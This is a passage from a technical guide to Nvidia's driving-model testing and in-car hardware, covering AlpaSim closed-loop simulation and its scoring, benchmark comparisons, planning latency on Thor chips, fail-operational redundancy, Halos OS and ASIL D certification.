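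Varying a reconstructed scene also adds few kinds of events that weren't recorded. Asset Harvester goes somewhat further. Cao and colleagues used an image generator to replace recorded objects with unusual ones and then built 3D versions of the new objects, though someone still has to think of the unusual objects first.

Variants of a reconstructed scene are more useful for finding a model's limits than for adding to its count of passes. A developer can make the courier step out a tenth of a second earlier in each run until the car can no longer stop in time. Twenty such runs would be more informative than a thousand passes in scattered conditions, because they show how much margin the model has. Repeating them at dusk shows how much of that margin is lost in poor light.

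Tests split equally between snowy and dry conditions also can't show how often a model would fail in traffic, because no city has that mix of weather. The guide says that Li Auto deliberately increased the share of rare events in its library of 400,000 recorded clips for general driving, but also that the library reflects how often such events really happen. Both can be true only if Li Auto gives the rare clips less weight when it calculates an overall result.

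## Running and scoring the driving model in closed-loop simulation

AlpaSim, Nvidia's open simulator, runs a driving model in NuRec scenes and scores the result. According to Nvidia, it came with roughly 900 reconstructed scenes of 20 seconds each.

### One cycle, a tenth of a second

AlpaSim consists of separate programs, called services, that exchange messages through the gRPC protocol. The central service, the Runtime, holds the state of the simulated world, such as the time and the position of every road user. In Nvidia's settings for the Alpamayo models, the driving model plans once per cycle, and each cycle covers a tenth of a second.

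Radiance Fields' *NVIDIA Unveils AlpaSim at CES* describes a loop in which the Runtime sends the current state to two services at once. The Renderer, which is NuRec, produces the camera images (from four cameras for Alpamayo). TrafficSim determines where the other road users go next, and in the simplest setting it replays the recording. The Driver service runs the driving model on the images and the car's recent motion to produce a trajectory. The car follows only the first tenth of a second of that trajectory before a new one replaces it.

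A car has only a steering wheel and pedals, so the Controller service converts the planned positions into steering and acceleration, and a simplified vehicle model calculates how the car moves. In the usual simplified model, a car with speed v, wheelbase L and front wheels turned by an angle δ changes its heading in one cycle by

(v / L) × tan δ × 0.1.

At 15 metres per second, a car with a 3-metre wheelbase and its wheels turned by half a degree changes heading by a quarter of a degree. The Physics service then sets the car on the road surface. The Runtime logs the new state and starts the next cycle.

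The way a simulator turns a model's plan into steering and braking can determine the test result. In *Lao Siji*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026) adapted openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance model, to drive in AlpaSim. They found that AlpaSim's controller is designed to match the planned positions, and nothing in it favors gentle steering. In 32 of 433 scenes, the plan required harder braking than the brakes could deliver, so the controller used the steering instead and the car spun. A layer of rules between the model and the controller stopped the spins and, with its other rules for speed, raised the average score from 0.785 to 0.908. From the lower score alone, a developer would probably have attributed the problem to the neural network.

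### Servers and running time

Nvidia tested its largest model on 913 scenes. Rendering 20 seconds of each scene with four cameras, each at ten images a second, requires 730,400 images. At NuRec's stated speed of 100 images a second, one processor would need about two hours. The driving model can take far longer. If it made one plan for each set of four images and needed one second per plan, the 182,600 plans would take about 51 hours.

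AlpaSim shortens this by running several scenes at once. While the Renderer draws one scene, the Driver plans for another, and the operator can run extra copies of the slowest service on other processors. Nvidia sells its RTX PRO servers for this kind of work, but the AlpaSim tutorial runs a small driving model on a single graphics processor. The example for Alpamayo 2 Super uses two, and one optional navigation setting needs at least 70 gigabytes of memory on each.

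The simulated clock can stop while the model computes, but real traffic keeps moving. A car travelling at 15 metres per second covers 3 metres during a planning delay of 200 milliseconds. AlpaSim therefore lets developers add artificial delays. The research group KE:SAI runs a public competition, the AlpaSim challenge, with Nvidia and a laboratory at the University of Hong Kong. KE:SAI's *Making Progress Measurable* (2026) lists a limit of 16 gibibytes of graphics memory for entries and a target of ten plans a second.

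### Connecting other simulators

NVIDIA's *Expanding the Alpamayo Open Platform for Developing Reasoning AVs* describes a plugin system that lets developers replace AlpaSim's driving models, renderers and data sources. When CARLA requests images from NuRec without AlpaSim, CARLA does the Runtime's work of moving the cars and calculating the physics.

Foretellix's software is used before simulation. The company's *NVIDIA Alpamayo 2 Super Raises the Bar for Autonomous Driving* describes how the software selects scenarios from recorded drives and generates controlled variations of them for a simulator to run.

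The German company dSPACE makes equipment for testing car electronics, including rigs that feed simulated sensor data to a real control unit. The simulation can't pause while a real control unit is running, so a rig using NuRec images would need each one on time. 凤凰网's *英伟达GTC柏林扩大欧洲自动驾驶合作* (2026) lists dSPACE among Nvidia's partners for a new assessment process that includes such tests.

### How half a degree becomes half a metre

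Suppose the driving model always steers half a degree too far to the left on a straight road. At 15 metres per second, the car moves 1.5 metres in one cycle and drifts 1.3 centimetres to the left (1.5 m × sin 0.5°). After 4 seconds it has travelled 60 metres and is 52 centimetres off its line, enough to hit the van's mirror.

A better model with the same bias would steer back when it was off-centre. The last column of the table is for a model that corrects its heading by 2 degrees for every metre of offset.

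| Time | Offset from the recorded path in open-loop scoring, one step at a time | Offset without correction | Offset with correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 1.3 cm | 1.3 cm | 1.3 cm |
| 1 s | 1.3 cm | 13 cm | 10 cm |
| 2 s | 1.3 cm | 26 cm | 16 cm |
| 4 s | 1.3 cm | 52 cm | 22 cm |

The corrected car settles 25 centimetres from the centre, where the correction cancels the bias. Open-loop scoring puts the car back on the recorded path at every frame, so both models get the same result. (A plan several seconds long would show some of the drift, but it still wouldn't show whether the model corrects it.)

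Gao and colleagues found that, in every model they tested that had not trained in closed loop, leaving the road or the route caused 2.5 to 3.8 times as many failed scenes as front collisions did. To correct this, they let their own model drive in simulation, collected the moments when it drifted, and trained it on paths leading back to the lane. Omitting those examples from the final training lowered the model's score by 0.117.

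They also trained variants for longer on human recordings alone. The longest-trained of these had the smallest open-loop error but added the most at-fault failures.

### What the scores count

| Measure | Usual definition | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Collision | the ego vehicle's outline overlaps another object | ignores who caused it |
| At-fault collision | a collision that the rules blame on the ego vehicle, such as driving into the car ahead | may excuse abrupt braking that gets the car hit from behind |
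| Leaving the road | part of the outline is outside the drivable area | depends on an accurate map |
| Progress | distance along the route, divided by the recorded driver's distance | rewards haste |
| Comfort | acceleration and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) stay within limits | penalises a necessary emergency stop |
| Distance between failures | total distance divided by the number of failures | treats a scraped kerb like an injured courier |

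Most benchmarks combine several of these. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes the score of NAVSIM, an older test in which the model plans once and the simulator follows that plan for a few seconds. The score is

no collision × on the road × (5 × progress + 5 × time to collision + 2 × comfort) / 12,

and each term lies between 0 and 1. Time to collision is the gap to another road user divided by the closing speed, and the term falls to 0 if that time gets too short.

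If the five terms were averaged instead of multiplied, a car that hit the courier but did everything else perfectly would still score 0.8.

KE:SAI illustrates the advantage of a simplified NAVSIM score over measuring a plan's distance from a recording. In its example, the recorded driver travels at 100 kilometres an hour. A plan that slows to 70 in the same lane is on average 18.75 metres from the recording, while one that swerves 1.8 metres off the road is on average only 0.90 metres from it. The NAVSIM score is 0.70 for the slower plan and 0 for the swerving one.

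The AlpaSim challenge uses a simpler rule for each scene on its main track, according to Gao and colleagues. A drive gets 0 if the car causes a collision, leaves the road, or strays 4 metres or more sideways from the route corridor. Otherwise it gets

min(p / 0.8, 1),

where p is the progress relative to the recorded driver. A car that covers 60% of the distance gets 0.75, and anything from 80% upwards gets 1.

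### Equal scores, twice the collisions

A rule of this kind prevents good progress from offsetting a collision within one scene, but not when scores are averaged across scenes. Suppose model A hits someone in 1 of 100 scenes, scoring 0 there, and gets full marks in the rest, for an average of 0.99. Model B never hits anything, but in 20 scenes it covers only 70% of the recorded distance. It scores 0.875 in each of those scenes and full marks in the rest, for an average of 0.975, so it ranks below model A.

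Gao and colleagues report a real case. The table shows how many of the 433 scenes each model scored 0 in, grouped by cause.

| Model | Average score | Left road or route | Front collision, at fault | Other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| openpilot, after extra training on human recordings | 0.766 | 56 | 15 | 20 | 91 |
| KE:SAI's policy | 0.774 | 29 | 31 | 3 | 63 |
| Lao Siji | 0.907 | 16 | 15 | 4 | 35 |

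The first two models have nearly the same score, but KE:SAI's had front collisions twice as often. It failed in fewer scenes overall, so slower progress must have offset that advantage in its score. Between the first and third rows, training in simulation raised the score by 0.14 but left the number of front collisions at 15. In scenes with pedestrians near the path, the number stayed at five or six.

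An older mechanism prevents most front collisions in Lao Siji. The original openpilot estimates the distance and speed of the vehicle ahead, and a fixed rule limits the car's speed accordingly. Without that limit, the number of scenes with front collisions rose from 15 to 76.

Combined scores also differ from human judgments of which of two drives is better. *DriveCritic*, by researchers at the University of Michigan and Nvidia, reports that the extended NAVSIM score matched human preferences in 46.6% of difficult pairs, slightly worse than chance. A language model trained for the task matched them in 76.0%. The researchers had picked pairs in which the better drive depends on context, so the score would do better on ordinary driving.

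The challenge organisers combine scenes by a method from educational testing, item response theory, which estimates the ability of each model and the difficulty of each scene together. In its basic form, a model of ability A passes a scene of difficulty D with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−(A − D))).

If a model's ability equals a scene's difficulty, its chance of success is 50%, rising to 88% if its ability is 2 units higher. A model therefore can't rank highly just because the test contains many easy motorway scenes. But a single ability figure still combines steering and braking, and the organisers publish a separate safety metric.

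A scoring program can also contain mistakes. NVIDIA's *AlpaSim E2E Closed Loop Challenge* (2026) records that on 22 October the organisers corrected false reports of cars leaving the route and re-evaluated every official result. Earlier, the program had skipped the off-road check on one of the two tracks, and in some scenes it reported violations even when the car followed the recorded human path. Replaying the human drive is an easy way to find such errors before judging any model.

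### AlpaJudge grades explanations

Nvidia announced AlpaJudge on 21 October 2026. It grades the written explanation that accompanies a trajectory, not the driving itself. A car can brake correctly for a courier and still get a low grade because its explanation attributes the braking to a traffic light.

NVIDIA uses AlpaJudge both for rewards and to choose training examples that a model could learn from. When it introduced AlpaJudge, the company did not report how often the grader's scores match those of people. The 92% agreement reported in *Alpamayo-R1* was for a different grader, GPT-5.

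A developer considering such a judge would want to know how closely its ratings match people's on fluent but wrong explanations in particular, because the ratings can match on thousands of easy texts even if the judge misses those.

*Drive the Thoughts* (2026) describes a way to use AlpaSim to study whether the model's explanations fit its trajectories. The researchers ran Alpamayo 1.5 in NuRec scenes chosen to cover 40 categories of road and traffic, and stored each explanation with the trajectory that followed. Two of them then judged the pairs from the video up to the moment of planning, so they couldn't use hindsight.

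### Nvidia's own results

For Alpamayo 2 Super, NVIDIA reports an AlpaSim Score of 1.50 ± 0.13 on 913 scenes, compared with 1.37 ± 0.10 for Alpamayo 1.5. NVIDIA doesn't define the score, explain the plus-or-minus figures, or give the number of runs per scene.

The score of 1.50 is probably the number of kilometres driven per incident. It can't be the average that Gao and colleagues use, because it exceeds 1. At an assumed average speed of 10 metres per second, 913 scenes of 20 seconds add up to 183 kilometres, so a score of 1.50 would mean about 122 incidents. A count of that size typically varies by its square root, which here is 11, or 9%. That equals 0.14 on the score, close to the published 0.13.

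The result doesn't establish that the larger model drives better, because the two scores differ by 0.13 and their combined uncertainty is √(0.13² + 0.10²), or 0.16. Both models probably drove the same scenes, so a scene-by-scene comparison might show whether one drives better, but Nvidia gives only the totals.

An Nvidia marketing page gives a score of 0.81 ± 0.01 on 910 scenes without naming the model. The uncertainty is about a tenth as large as those of the other two scores, so Nvidia must have used many more runs or calculated something else. The three figures aren't comparable enough to rank.

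Repeated runs matter because the driving model chooses its trajectory partly at random, and runs from the same start can end differently. If the model hits the courier in one run out of five, a single run has an 80% chance of missing the problem. That chance falls to 17% with eight runs, the number in one of Nvidia's examples, and to 3% with sixteen.

Gao and colleagues ran each scene once, but trained the model three times from different random starts. The three versions scored 0.908, 0.912 and 0.902. The researchers concluded from earlier trials that a difference in score between two models is meaningful only if it exceeds 0.020 when each model is trained three times, or 0.034 when each is trained once.

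Even the best of these results is far from robotaxi standard. Lao Siji caused a collision or left the road in about 30 of the 433 scenes. If each scene lasts 20 seconds, that is about one failure every five minutes of driving, though the scenes may be harder than average city driving.

### A 68-million-parameter policy beats Alpamayo

In November 2026, KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* presented a driving policy (a model that turns observations into actions) with 68 million parameters. Training took less than a day on one server with eight H100 processors. In AlpaSim, the policy scored higher than Alpamayo 1 and 1.5, which each have about 150 times as many parameters.

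The policy takes as input the current front-camera image, one from a second earlier, the vehicle's speed and, optionally, three target points 40, 60 and 80 metres ahead on the route. KE:SAI trained it without language data on about 1,800 hours of public recordings, compared with 80,000 hours for Alpamayo.

A model can learn shortcuts from both its speed and its target points. Cars mostly keep their current speed, so a model can do well in training by copying it, but then it brakes too late. It can also learn to steer toward a target point even when that point is off the road. KE:SAI therefore trained in three stages. The network first learned to recognise roads and objects, then learned to drive with its speed as an input, and received target points only in the last stage. Even then, the researchers removed each point 91% of the time, so three quarters of the examples had none.

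The two models had different information about where to go, which is one reason the result doesn't show that a small model understands traffic better than a large one. When Gao and colleagues tested KE:SAI's policy, they gave it target points from the recorded route, as its developers intended. The released Alpamayo 1 takes no navigation instructions, and Alpamayo 2 Super takes them only as text. Exact points are a large advantage at junctions in a test that fails any car 4 metres outside the route corridor. Lao Siji also depends on them. When Gao and colleagues emptied its memory of route points, it left the route in 16 scenes instead of 5.

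KE:SAI's training data also included about 7 hours of AlpaSim's own training scenes, roughly 1,260 clips of 20 seconds. That may have accustomed the policy to the look of NuRec images, but it probably explains less than the route does. Gao and colleagues raised openpilot's score from 0.377 to 0.766 with human recordings alone, before training it on any simulated drives, and a main change was that the model could now take a route as input.

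(Gao and colleagues list KE:SAI's policy as trained in closed loop, whereas KE:SAI describes it as pure imitation of human driving. The likely cause is KE:SAI's name for its last stage, "posttraining", which other researchers often use for training in simulation.)

The models also have different purposes. Nvidia describes Alpamayo models as teachers that run in a data centre, and AlpaSim doesn't score explanations, answers to questions or labels. But Nvidia also promotes Alpamayo's reasoning as an aid in rare and difficult situations, and if it helped much in these scenes, a policy with one camera and no language should not have scored higher. Either the reasoning contributes little to the driving so far, or AlpaSim's scenes seldom require it. Most scenes probably don't require it, because a car can get nearly full marks in 20 seconds of replayed traffic by keeping to its route and not hitting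 the car in front.

Testing both models without target points, and on scenes people had selected as requiring judgement, would help decide between these explanations. KE:SAI has made this easier by releasing its data, code and a log of more than 50 experiments, including the failures.

### Tuning a model to its own examiner

Nvidia's AlpaGym software trains driving models by reinforcement learning inside AlpaSim. According to Nvidia, developers build the rewards from AlpaSim's own metrics. If they then report an AlpaSim score, they have trained and tested the model in the same simulator. The 48.9% improvement that Nvidia reports for Alpamayo 2 Edge came from training in AlpaGym, so some of the gain may apply only in AlpaSim and not on real roads.

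Gao and colleagues describe several features that a model could exploit. The scoring program doesn't check traffic lights, so running a red light isn't penalised unless it leads to a collision. The other cars replay the recording, so a model that stops correctly at a light and sets off a little late gets hit from behind. Both features favour a car that hurries. In 31 of the 35 front collisions whose timing the researchers could compare, Lao Siji was ahead of the human driver, typically by 2 seconds. The researchers suspect their own rules against slow driving contributed.

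Choosing among many versions has a similar effect, even without any training in the simulator. Scores from repeated training runs of Lao Siji had a standard deviation of about 0.009. If a team trained 20 equally good versions and kept the highest scorer, its score would exceed their true level by about 0.017 through luck alone. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that they selected their method, rules and final version on the same 433 scenes, so the 0.907 score is somewhat inflated.

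The standard protection is to test on scenes that developers never see. The challenge uses thousands of them, from ten countries across its two tracks. Teams may make only three official submissions a month, because they can learn a little about the hidden scenes from each score. An earlier version of Lao Siji came third on this hidden test, so its strength extends beyond the scenes its developers knew.

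Held-out scenes from AlpaSim still share its renderer, controller and scoring rules, so a separate simulator is a stronger check. Gao and colleagues also ran the models in HUGSIM, an academic simulator that was not used to train any of the models in the table. They also ran them on NAVSIM, where the maximum score is 100.

| Model | Trained on AlpaSim scenes | AlpaSim | HUGSIM | NAVSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
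| AutoVLA | no | 0.185 | 0.280 | 89.5 |
| WA-JEPA | no | 0.331 | 0.461 | 91.7 |
| DrivoR | no | 0.349 | 0.322 | 93.7 |
| openpilot | no | 0.377 | 0.182 | 82.0 |
| KE:SAI's policy | yes | 0.774 | 0.457 | 88.6 |
| Lao Siji | yes | 0.907 | 0.460 | 88.5 |

Lao Siji scores almost three times as high as WA-JEPA in AlpaSim, but the two are level in HUGSIM. Much of the lead therefore seems specific to AlpaSim's conditions, though some of what Lao Siji learned carries over to HUGSIM, because the same training raised openpilot's score there from 0.182 to 0.460. Lao Siji also beat WA-JEPA by 49.4 to 36.2 on Odyssey, a third simulator with longer routes, but Lao Siji's training recordings overlapped with 68 of the 100 routes.

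The challenge organisers turn off Nvidia's Harmonizer, which alters the look of the images, for the first round and turn it on for the finalists' extra run on the main track. A model that had adapted to the faults of uncorrected NuRec images could do worse in that run.

New scenes also don't help much if they contain the same kinds of hazard as the old ones. KE:SAI's *Talks* includes a September 2026 lecture on Fail2Drive, a CARLA test with 100 pairs of routes that adds 30 unfamiliar objects and 70 new situations. Leading policies did much worse on these additions. They had memorised how to get around the obstacles from their training and ignored unfamiliar ones.

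## The computer, sensors and safety software in the car

A model that does well in AlpaSim still has to run in a car, which has far less hardware than a data centre. According to Nvidia's September post, its Hyperion 10 reference design has two DRIVE AGX Thor chips, 14 cameras, nine radars, three lidars and 12 ultrasonic sensors, which measure short distances with sound. Carmakers can adopt the whole set or adapt it.

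### From one lidar to three

Hyperion 10 had one lidar when Nvidia presented it in October 2025, according to Counterpoint Research and Fierce Sensors' *Sensors are key to Nvidia tie-up with Uber for 100k robotaxis*. The September post doesn't explain the change, and Nvidia has kept the name. Nvidia's undated specification table still shows one lidar, and also lists four cameras inside the car and microphones outside it. A buyer would therefore need to ask how many lidars a robotaxi "built on Hyperion 10" has.

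| Version | Chips | Cameras | Radars | Lidars | Ultrasonic sensors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperion 8 | two Orin | 12 | 9 | 1 | 12 |
| Hyperion 9, as planned | Atlan | 14 | 9 | 3 | 20 |
| Hyperion 10, October 2025 | two Thor | 14 | 9 | 1 | 12 |
| Hyperion 10, September 2026 | two Thor | 14 | 9 | 3 | 12 |

Digital Engineering 24/7 had already reported three lidars for Nvidia's Hyperion 9. The extra two probably cover the sides of the car, which a single forward-facing lidar can't measure.

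When NVIDIA introduced Hyperion 8, it described the two Orin chips as ample for Level 4 driving, but the current specification table rates that version only up to Level 3. This change is a reason for caution about a newer promise in NVIDIA's *Robotaxi and Autonomous Vehicle Solutions* that software updates, rather than new hardware, will take a Hyperion car from Level 2 to Level 4.

### Thor's computing power

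Thor can perform up to 1,000 trillion operations a second on 8-bit integers, or 2,000 trillion on 4-bit floating-point numbers, according to NVIDIA's *DRIVE AGX Developer Kits*. Its predecessor, Orin, reaches 254 trillion on 8-bit integers, so Thor is about four times as fast at that precision. A 4-bit number can take only 16 values, so a developer who converts a model to that format has to check that the rounding hasn't changed how the model drives.

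Most networks probably can't use all of the car chip's 2,000 trillion operations per second. NVIDIA rates a robot module with a closely related Thor chip at 2,070 trillion 4-bit operations per second for sparse networks and 1,035 trillion for dense ones. In a sparse network, many parameters are zero in a regular pattern, so the chip can skip them. The car chip's figure is close to the sparse one, so an ordinary dense network would probably reach about half of it.

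Each Thor in the developer kit has 64 gigabytes of memory, which it can read at up to 273 gigabytes a second. NVIDIA (2025) lists a power draw of 350 watts for the whole kit, not the chip alone. The robot module draws 40 to 130 watts, according to TechRepublic's *Nvidia’s Jetson AGX Thor ‘Robot Brain’ Is Now Available*. Over ten hours of driving, two computers would use 7 kilowatt-hours at the kit's 350 watts, or 2.6 kilowatt-hours at the module's maximum of 130 watts.

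### How long a plan takes

Writing the explanation token by token can take most of an Alpamayo model's planning time. *OOM-Free Alpamayo via CPU-GPU Memory Swapping for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports that this step took 78.5% of the total.

The cause is memory speed, because the chip has to read nearly all of the backbone's parameters from memory for each token. Alpamayo 1 needs about 24 gigabytes, so it would fit in Thor's 64. But its backbone and output layer take up 16.5 gigabytes, and at 273 gigabytes a second, Thor would need 60 milliseconds to read them for each token. *FlashDrive* (2026) reports 262.5 milliseconds to write an explanation at 56.5 tokens a second, which implies about 15 tokens. The table shows the shortest time Thor could take to write 15 tokens one by one.

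| Model and number format | Data read per token | Time per token | 15 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo 1, 16 bits | 16.5 GB | 60 ms | 900 ms |
| Alpamayo 1, 4 bits | 4.1 GB | 15 ms | 230 ms |
| Alpamayo 2 Edge, if stored in 4 bits | 1 GB | 3.7 ms | 55 ms |

Software can beat these times by drafting several tokens and checking them in one pass. Without that speedup, a short explanation could take more than half of a tenth-of-a-second cycle, which is why a model for the car has to be small and why Alpamayo 2 Edge skips its reasoning in routine driving.

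Measured times for whole plans vary widely.

| Test | Time per plan | Distance travelled at 30 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's own test in *Alpamayo-R1* | 99 ms | 3.0 m |
| Alpamayo 1 before FlashDrive's changes | 704 ms | 21 m |
| Alpamayo 1 with FlashDrive | 155 ms | 4.7 m |

*Alpamayo-R1* reports a time of 99 milliseconds on an RTX 6000 Pro, a workstation processor with much faster memory than Thor's, so the timing gives little indication of how fast the model would run in a production car. The paper also reports that the model drove a test car on city streets without human intervention.

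FlashDrive's speedup raised the error of the best of six trajectories from 0.80 to 0.91 metres, but lowered the error with a single trajectory from 1.87 to 1.66 metres. The single-trajectory error matters more in a car, which can follow only one path.

According to 凤凰网, Nvidia designed Alpamayo 2 Edge to produce ten plans a second (10 hertz) on Thor. A car at 30 metres per second, a normal motorway speed, travels 3 metres between plans. NVIDIA (2026) expects the first production cars with distilled Alpamayo models around the end of 2026 or early 2027.

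### From the camera to the brakes

Planning is only part of the delay between sensing and braking. A camera sends its image over a cable to Thor, where a dedicated circuit turns the raw sensor values into a usable picture. Lidar and radar data arrive over Ethernet. After the model plans a trajectory, a controller converts it into a braking command, which travels over the car's internal network to the brakes. The brakes then take time to build up force.

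Suppose a tyre lying on the motorway comes into view just after the camera has taken an image. In this example, planning takes a full tenth of a second. The times for the camera, the network and the brakes are assumptions.

| Step | Time | Distance at 30 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting for the next image that the model uses | 0–100 ms | 0–3 m |
| Exposure, readout and transfer | 40 ms | 1.2 m |
| Planning | 100 ms | 3 m |
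| Controller and network | 20 ms | 0.6 m |
| Brakes building up force | 200 ms | 6 m |
| Total | 360–460 ms | 10.8–13.8 m |

Braking at 8 metres per second squared then takes another 56 metres. Small delays matter because the car loses most of its speed in the second half of that distance. If a further 100 milliseconds of delay adds 3 metres that the car doesn't have, it hits the obstacle at √(2 × 8 × 3), or 6.9 metres per second (25 kilometres an hour).

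A computer that produces ten plans a second may take longer than a tenth of a second to produce each one. If it works on two images at once, it could deliver a new plan every 100 milliseconds even if each plan took 200. Developers who add an artificial delay in AlpaSim should base it on the total time taken by the whole processing chain.

### Losing one chip on a motorway

A driverless car needs to be fail-operational. If one of its Thor chips fails, it keeps driving, possibly with reduced abilities, until it reaches a safe place. A fail-safe design, which switches the machine off, works for a lift but not for a driverless car in the middle lane at 30 metres per second.

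Nvidia claims in its September post that Hyperion 10 supports fail-operational driving after a sensor or computing component fails. Fierce Sensors reports that Ali Kani, who runs Nvidia's automotive business, made a similar promise about sensors at the launch, saying a redundant system would step in and bring the car to a safe stop. Neither statement explains what determines that a chip has failed or where the car stops, so the following description reflects common engineering practice rather than Nvidia's documented design.

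A failed chip can't be relied on to report its own failure. Nvidia's developer kit includes a separate safety microcontroller, a small processor that could detect it. Each Thor chip would send the microcontroller a signal every 10 milliseconds, for example, and after three missing signals the microcontroller would hand control to the other Thor. A car moving at 30 metres per second would travel 0.9 metres in that time. A chip that keeps sending signals while producing wrong results is harder to detect, so the microcontroller would also need to check its results.

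If one chip fails, the surviving chip must already be running a driving program, because starting one could take seconds. The car could follow its last plan while the program started, but it would not react if a vehicle ahead braked. An Alpamayo plan covers 6.4 seconds, or 192 metres at a constant 108 km/h.

Nobody in the car can take over, and a remote operator might lose the connection, so the car's own software has to choose where to stop. Braking gently from 30 metres per second, at 2 metres per second squared, takes 15 seconds and 225 metres. The simplest choice is to stop in the middle lane, where a lorry may hit the car from behind. Reaching the hard shoulder is safer but needs two lane changes, which require working side and rear sensors and software that can judge gaps. A reduced system that can do this is therefore almost a complete driving system.

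If one chip fails, the wiring determines which sensors still work. One developer kit has 18 camera inputs, enough for Hyperion's 14 outside cameras and four inside. If the carmaker connects every outside camera to both chips, the remaining chip still receives images from all around the car. If it divides the cameras between the chips, the car loses the images from those connected to the failed chip.

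Some failures can affect both chips. NVIDIA writes that they sit on a single board, so a crack, a coolant leak or a shared power fault could stop both unless the board has separate supplies and protection. A software bug could also crash both at once if they run the same program on the same images. The carmaker has to provide backup braking and steering too, because a spare computer doesn't help if the only brake circuit has failed.

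### The three layers of Halos OS

NVIDIA announced Halos OS in March 2026 as the safety software for Hyperion, and NVIDIA described its three layers in June.

The bottom layer, Halos Core, succeeds DriveOS, Nvidia's operating system for cars. It includes a hypervisor, software that divides a computer into isolated sections. If the program that runs the driving model crashes or fills its memory, emergency braking can continue in another section. All About Circuits reports that one configuration of the robot version runs Linux alongside QNX, an operating system for safety-critical machines. The hypervisor can't stop the model from sending a dangerous trajectory to the rest of the car, because trajectories are the model's normal output.

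Halos SDK, the middle layer, connects the driving software to the hardware. It gives every lidar the same interface, for example, so a carmaker can change lidar suppliers without rewriting the planner. A scheduler runs programs at predictable times, and programs can share an image without copying it, which saves time. The layer also handles and logs system errors, which would include a failed chip.

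The top layer, Halos Applications, contains rule-based functions such as automatic emergency braking and collision warnings. The Alpamayo models can also run in this layer. Nvidia describes the rule-based functions as guardrails for the AI.

### How a conventional stack checks the model

Nvidia's driving software, DRIVE AV, has two parts that run in parallel. According to Nvidia, one is an end-to-end model that turns images into a trajectory in a single network, and the other is a safety-certified stack with its own perception and planning. This second stack works conventionally, listing the objects around the car and applying rules to them.

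One way to combine the two is a veto. The model drives, and the conventional stack intervenes only when a rule requires it. With speed v, distance d to an obstacle and a delay t, the car needs to brake at

a = v² / (2 × (d − v × t)).

Suppose the car is passing the double-parked van at 10 metres per second when the courier steps out 12 metres ahead, and the model plans to continue. The car travels 3 metres during a 0.3-second delay, so stopping in the remaining 9 metres requires braking at 100 / (2 × 9), or about 5.6 metres per second squared. If the rule's limit is 5, the conventional stack overrides the model and brakes.

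The limit is a compromise between braking too early and braking too late. At 30 metres per second, the same rule makes the software brake when an obstacle is 99 metres away. At that distance it may mistake a shadow or a sign for an obstacle and brake hard in front of other traffic. Raising the limit to 7 lets the software wait until the obstacle is 73 metres away, but leaves little braking force in reserve on a wet road.

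The other way is to let both stacks plan a path and then choose between them. RoboHorizon's *Nvidia's AI Driver Hits the Road in a Mercedes, No LiDAR Needed* (2026) describes this arrangement for the Mercedes CLA, which uses one Orin chip. The car picks the safer and more comfortable path, which is usually the AI's, according to the article's account of remarks by Nvidia's Sarah Tariq. Nvidia describes something closer to a veto in the same car, with the model doing the core driving and the conventional stack adding guardrails. Both accounts can be true if the rules first remove unsafe paths and a score then ranks the rest.

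That score determines which path the car takes, so if it gives comfort a lot of weight, a smooth path that passes close to the courier could beat an abrupt stop. In announcing the Level-4-ready S-Class, Nvidia also promised end-to-end AI with conventional stacks running in parallel, but a robotaxi has no driver to correct the software if it chooses wrongly.

A fixed speed rule prevents most of Lao Siji's front collisions in AlpaSim, which is some evidence that simple rules help. But a distance rule isn't enough when the car moves into the oncoming lane to pass the van. The car then has to predict whether the cyclist will slow down, and the conventional stack may predict this no better than the model.

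### When both stacks miss the courier

The conventional stack can protect the courier only if it detects her. If both stacks rely on the front cameras and low sun blinds those cameras, both may miss her. The dangerous plan then passes the check, and nothing in the car reports a fault.

A small overlap in causes can destroy most of the benefit of a second stack. Suppose each stack misses a pedestrian once in 1,000 encounters. If the misses were independent, both would fail together once in a million. If a tenth of the misses have a shared cause, such as glare, the joint rate is

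0.1 × 0.001 + (0.9 × 0.001)² ≈ 0.0001,

or once in 10,000. That is a hundred times worse, and improving either stack's own software barely changes it.

Using different sensors is the best protection. Alpamayo models use only cameras, so a conventional stack that also uses Hyperion's radars and lidars, which don't depend on visible light, would have different information. Two more lidars could help with this. The CLA has no lidar, so the check has one fewer independent source of information.

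Both stacks can also make the same error because of problems that arise before the car is built. They may have learned from recordings with the same labelling mistakes, or use the same faulty camera calibration. NVIDIA's *Robotaxi and Autonomous Vehicle Safety* promises "independent safety checks" for Alpamayo. A buyer should ask what the checks are independent of, and what share of the model's serious errors the conventional stack also makes.

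Different sensors also give conflicting readings. If the radar detects something ahead but the cameras show an empty road, the car has to either brake or keep going without knowing whether the object is possibly a person or just a metal cover. Braking whenever any sensor detects an obstacle means the car misses fewer obstacles, but it also brakes for every sensor's false alarms.

### What ASIL D certification covers

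ISO 26262 is the car industry's standard for functional safety. Burke's *Safe Travels* quotes its definition of functional safety as the absence of unreasonable risk from hazards caused by malfunctions. The standard grades each hazard by how severe the injuries could be, how often the situation arises and how easily people can control it. The grades, called Automotive Safety Integrity Levels, run from A to D, with D requiring the most care. TÜV SÜD, a German testing organisation, certified version 5.2 of DriveOS to level B. Version 6.0 later reached level D, according to NVIDIA.

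Certification of an operating system means that assessors have examined how Nvidia specified, wrote and tested the software, and how it behaves when something breaks. The certificate supports claims about the system's behavior, for example that a crash in one section won't stop a program in another, or that the system will detect certain memory errors.

DriveOS can work correctly even when the driving decision is bad. For example, the Alpamayo model could receive a clear image of a courier, compute its output without error and deliver it on time, yet still steer the car into her. Engineers treat that kind of failure separately, under ISO 21448, a standard for hazards that arise without a malfunction.

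The certificate also doesn't automatically cover the car. Nvidia develops its platform without knowing which vehicle it will go into, so it has to make assumptions, for example about the power supply. ANAB (2025), the American body that accredits Nvidia's inspection lab, lists safety requirements for system integrators among the lab's criteria. If a carmaker ignores these requirements, the car can be unsafe even though its operating system is certified.

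Nvidia words its safety claims differently for different parts. It describes Halos Core as "compliant" with level D, says the Thor chip "supports up to" level D uses, and lists Hyperion 10 as "ASIL-D capable" in the specification table. But its current Hyperion page says the redundant computers and sensors "meet all ISO 26262 ASIL-D requirements". "Capable" is easier to defend for a reference design, because a carmaker can still undermine the redundancy, for example by connecting both chips to one fuse.

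### Testing the real computer with simulated sensors

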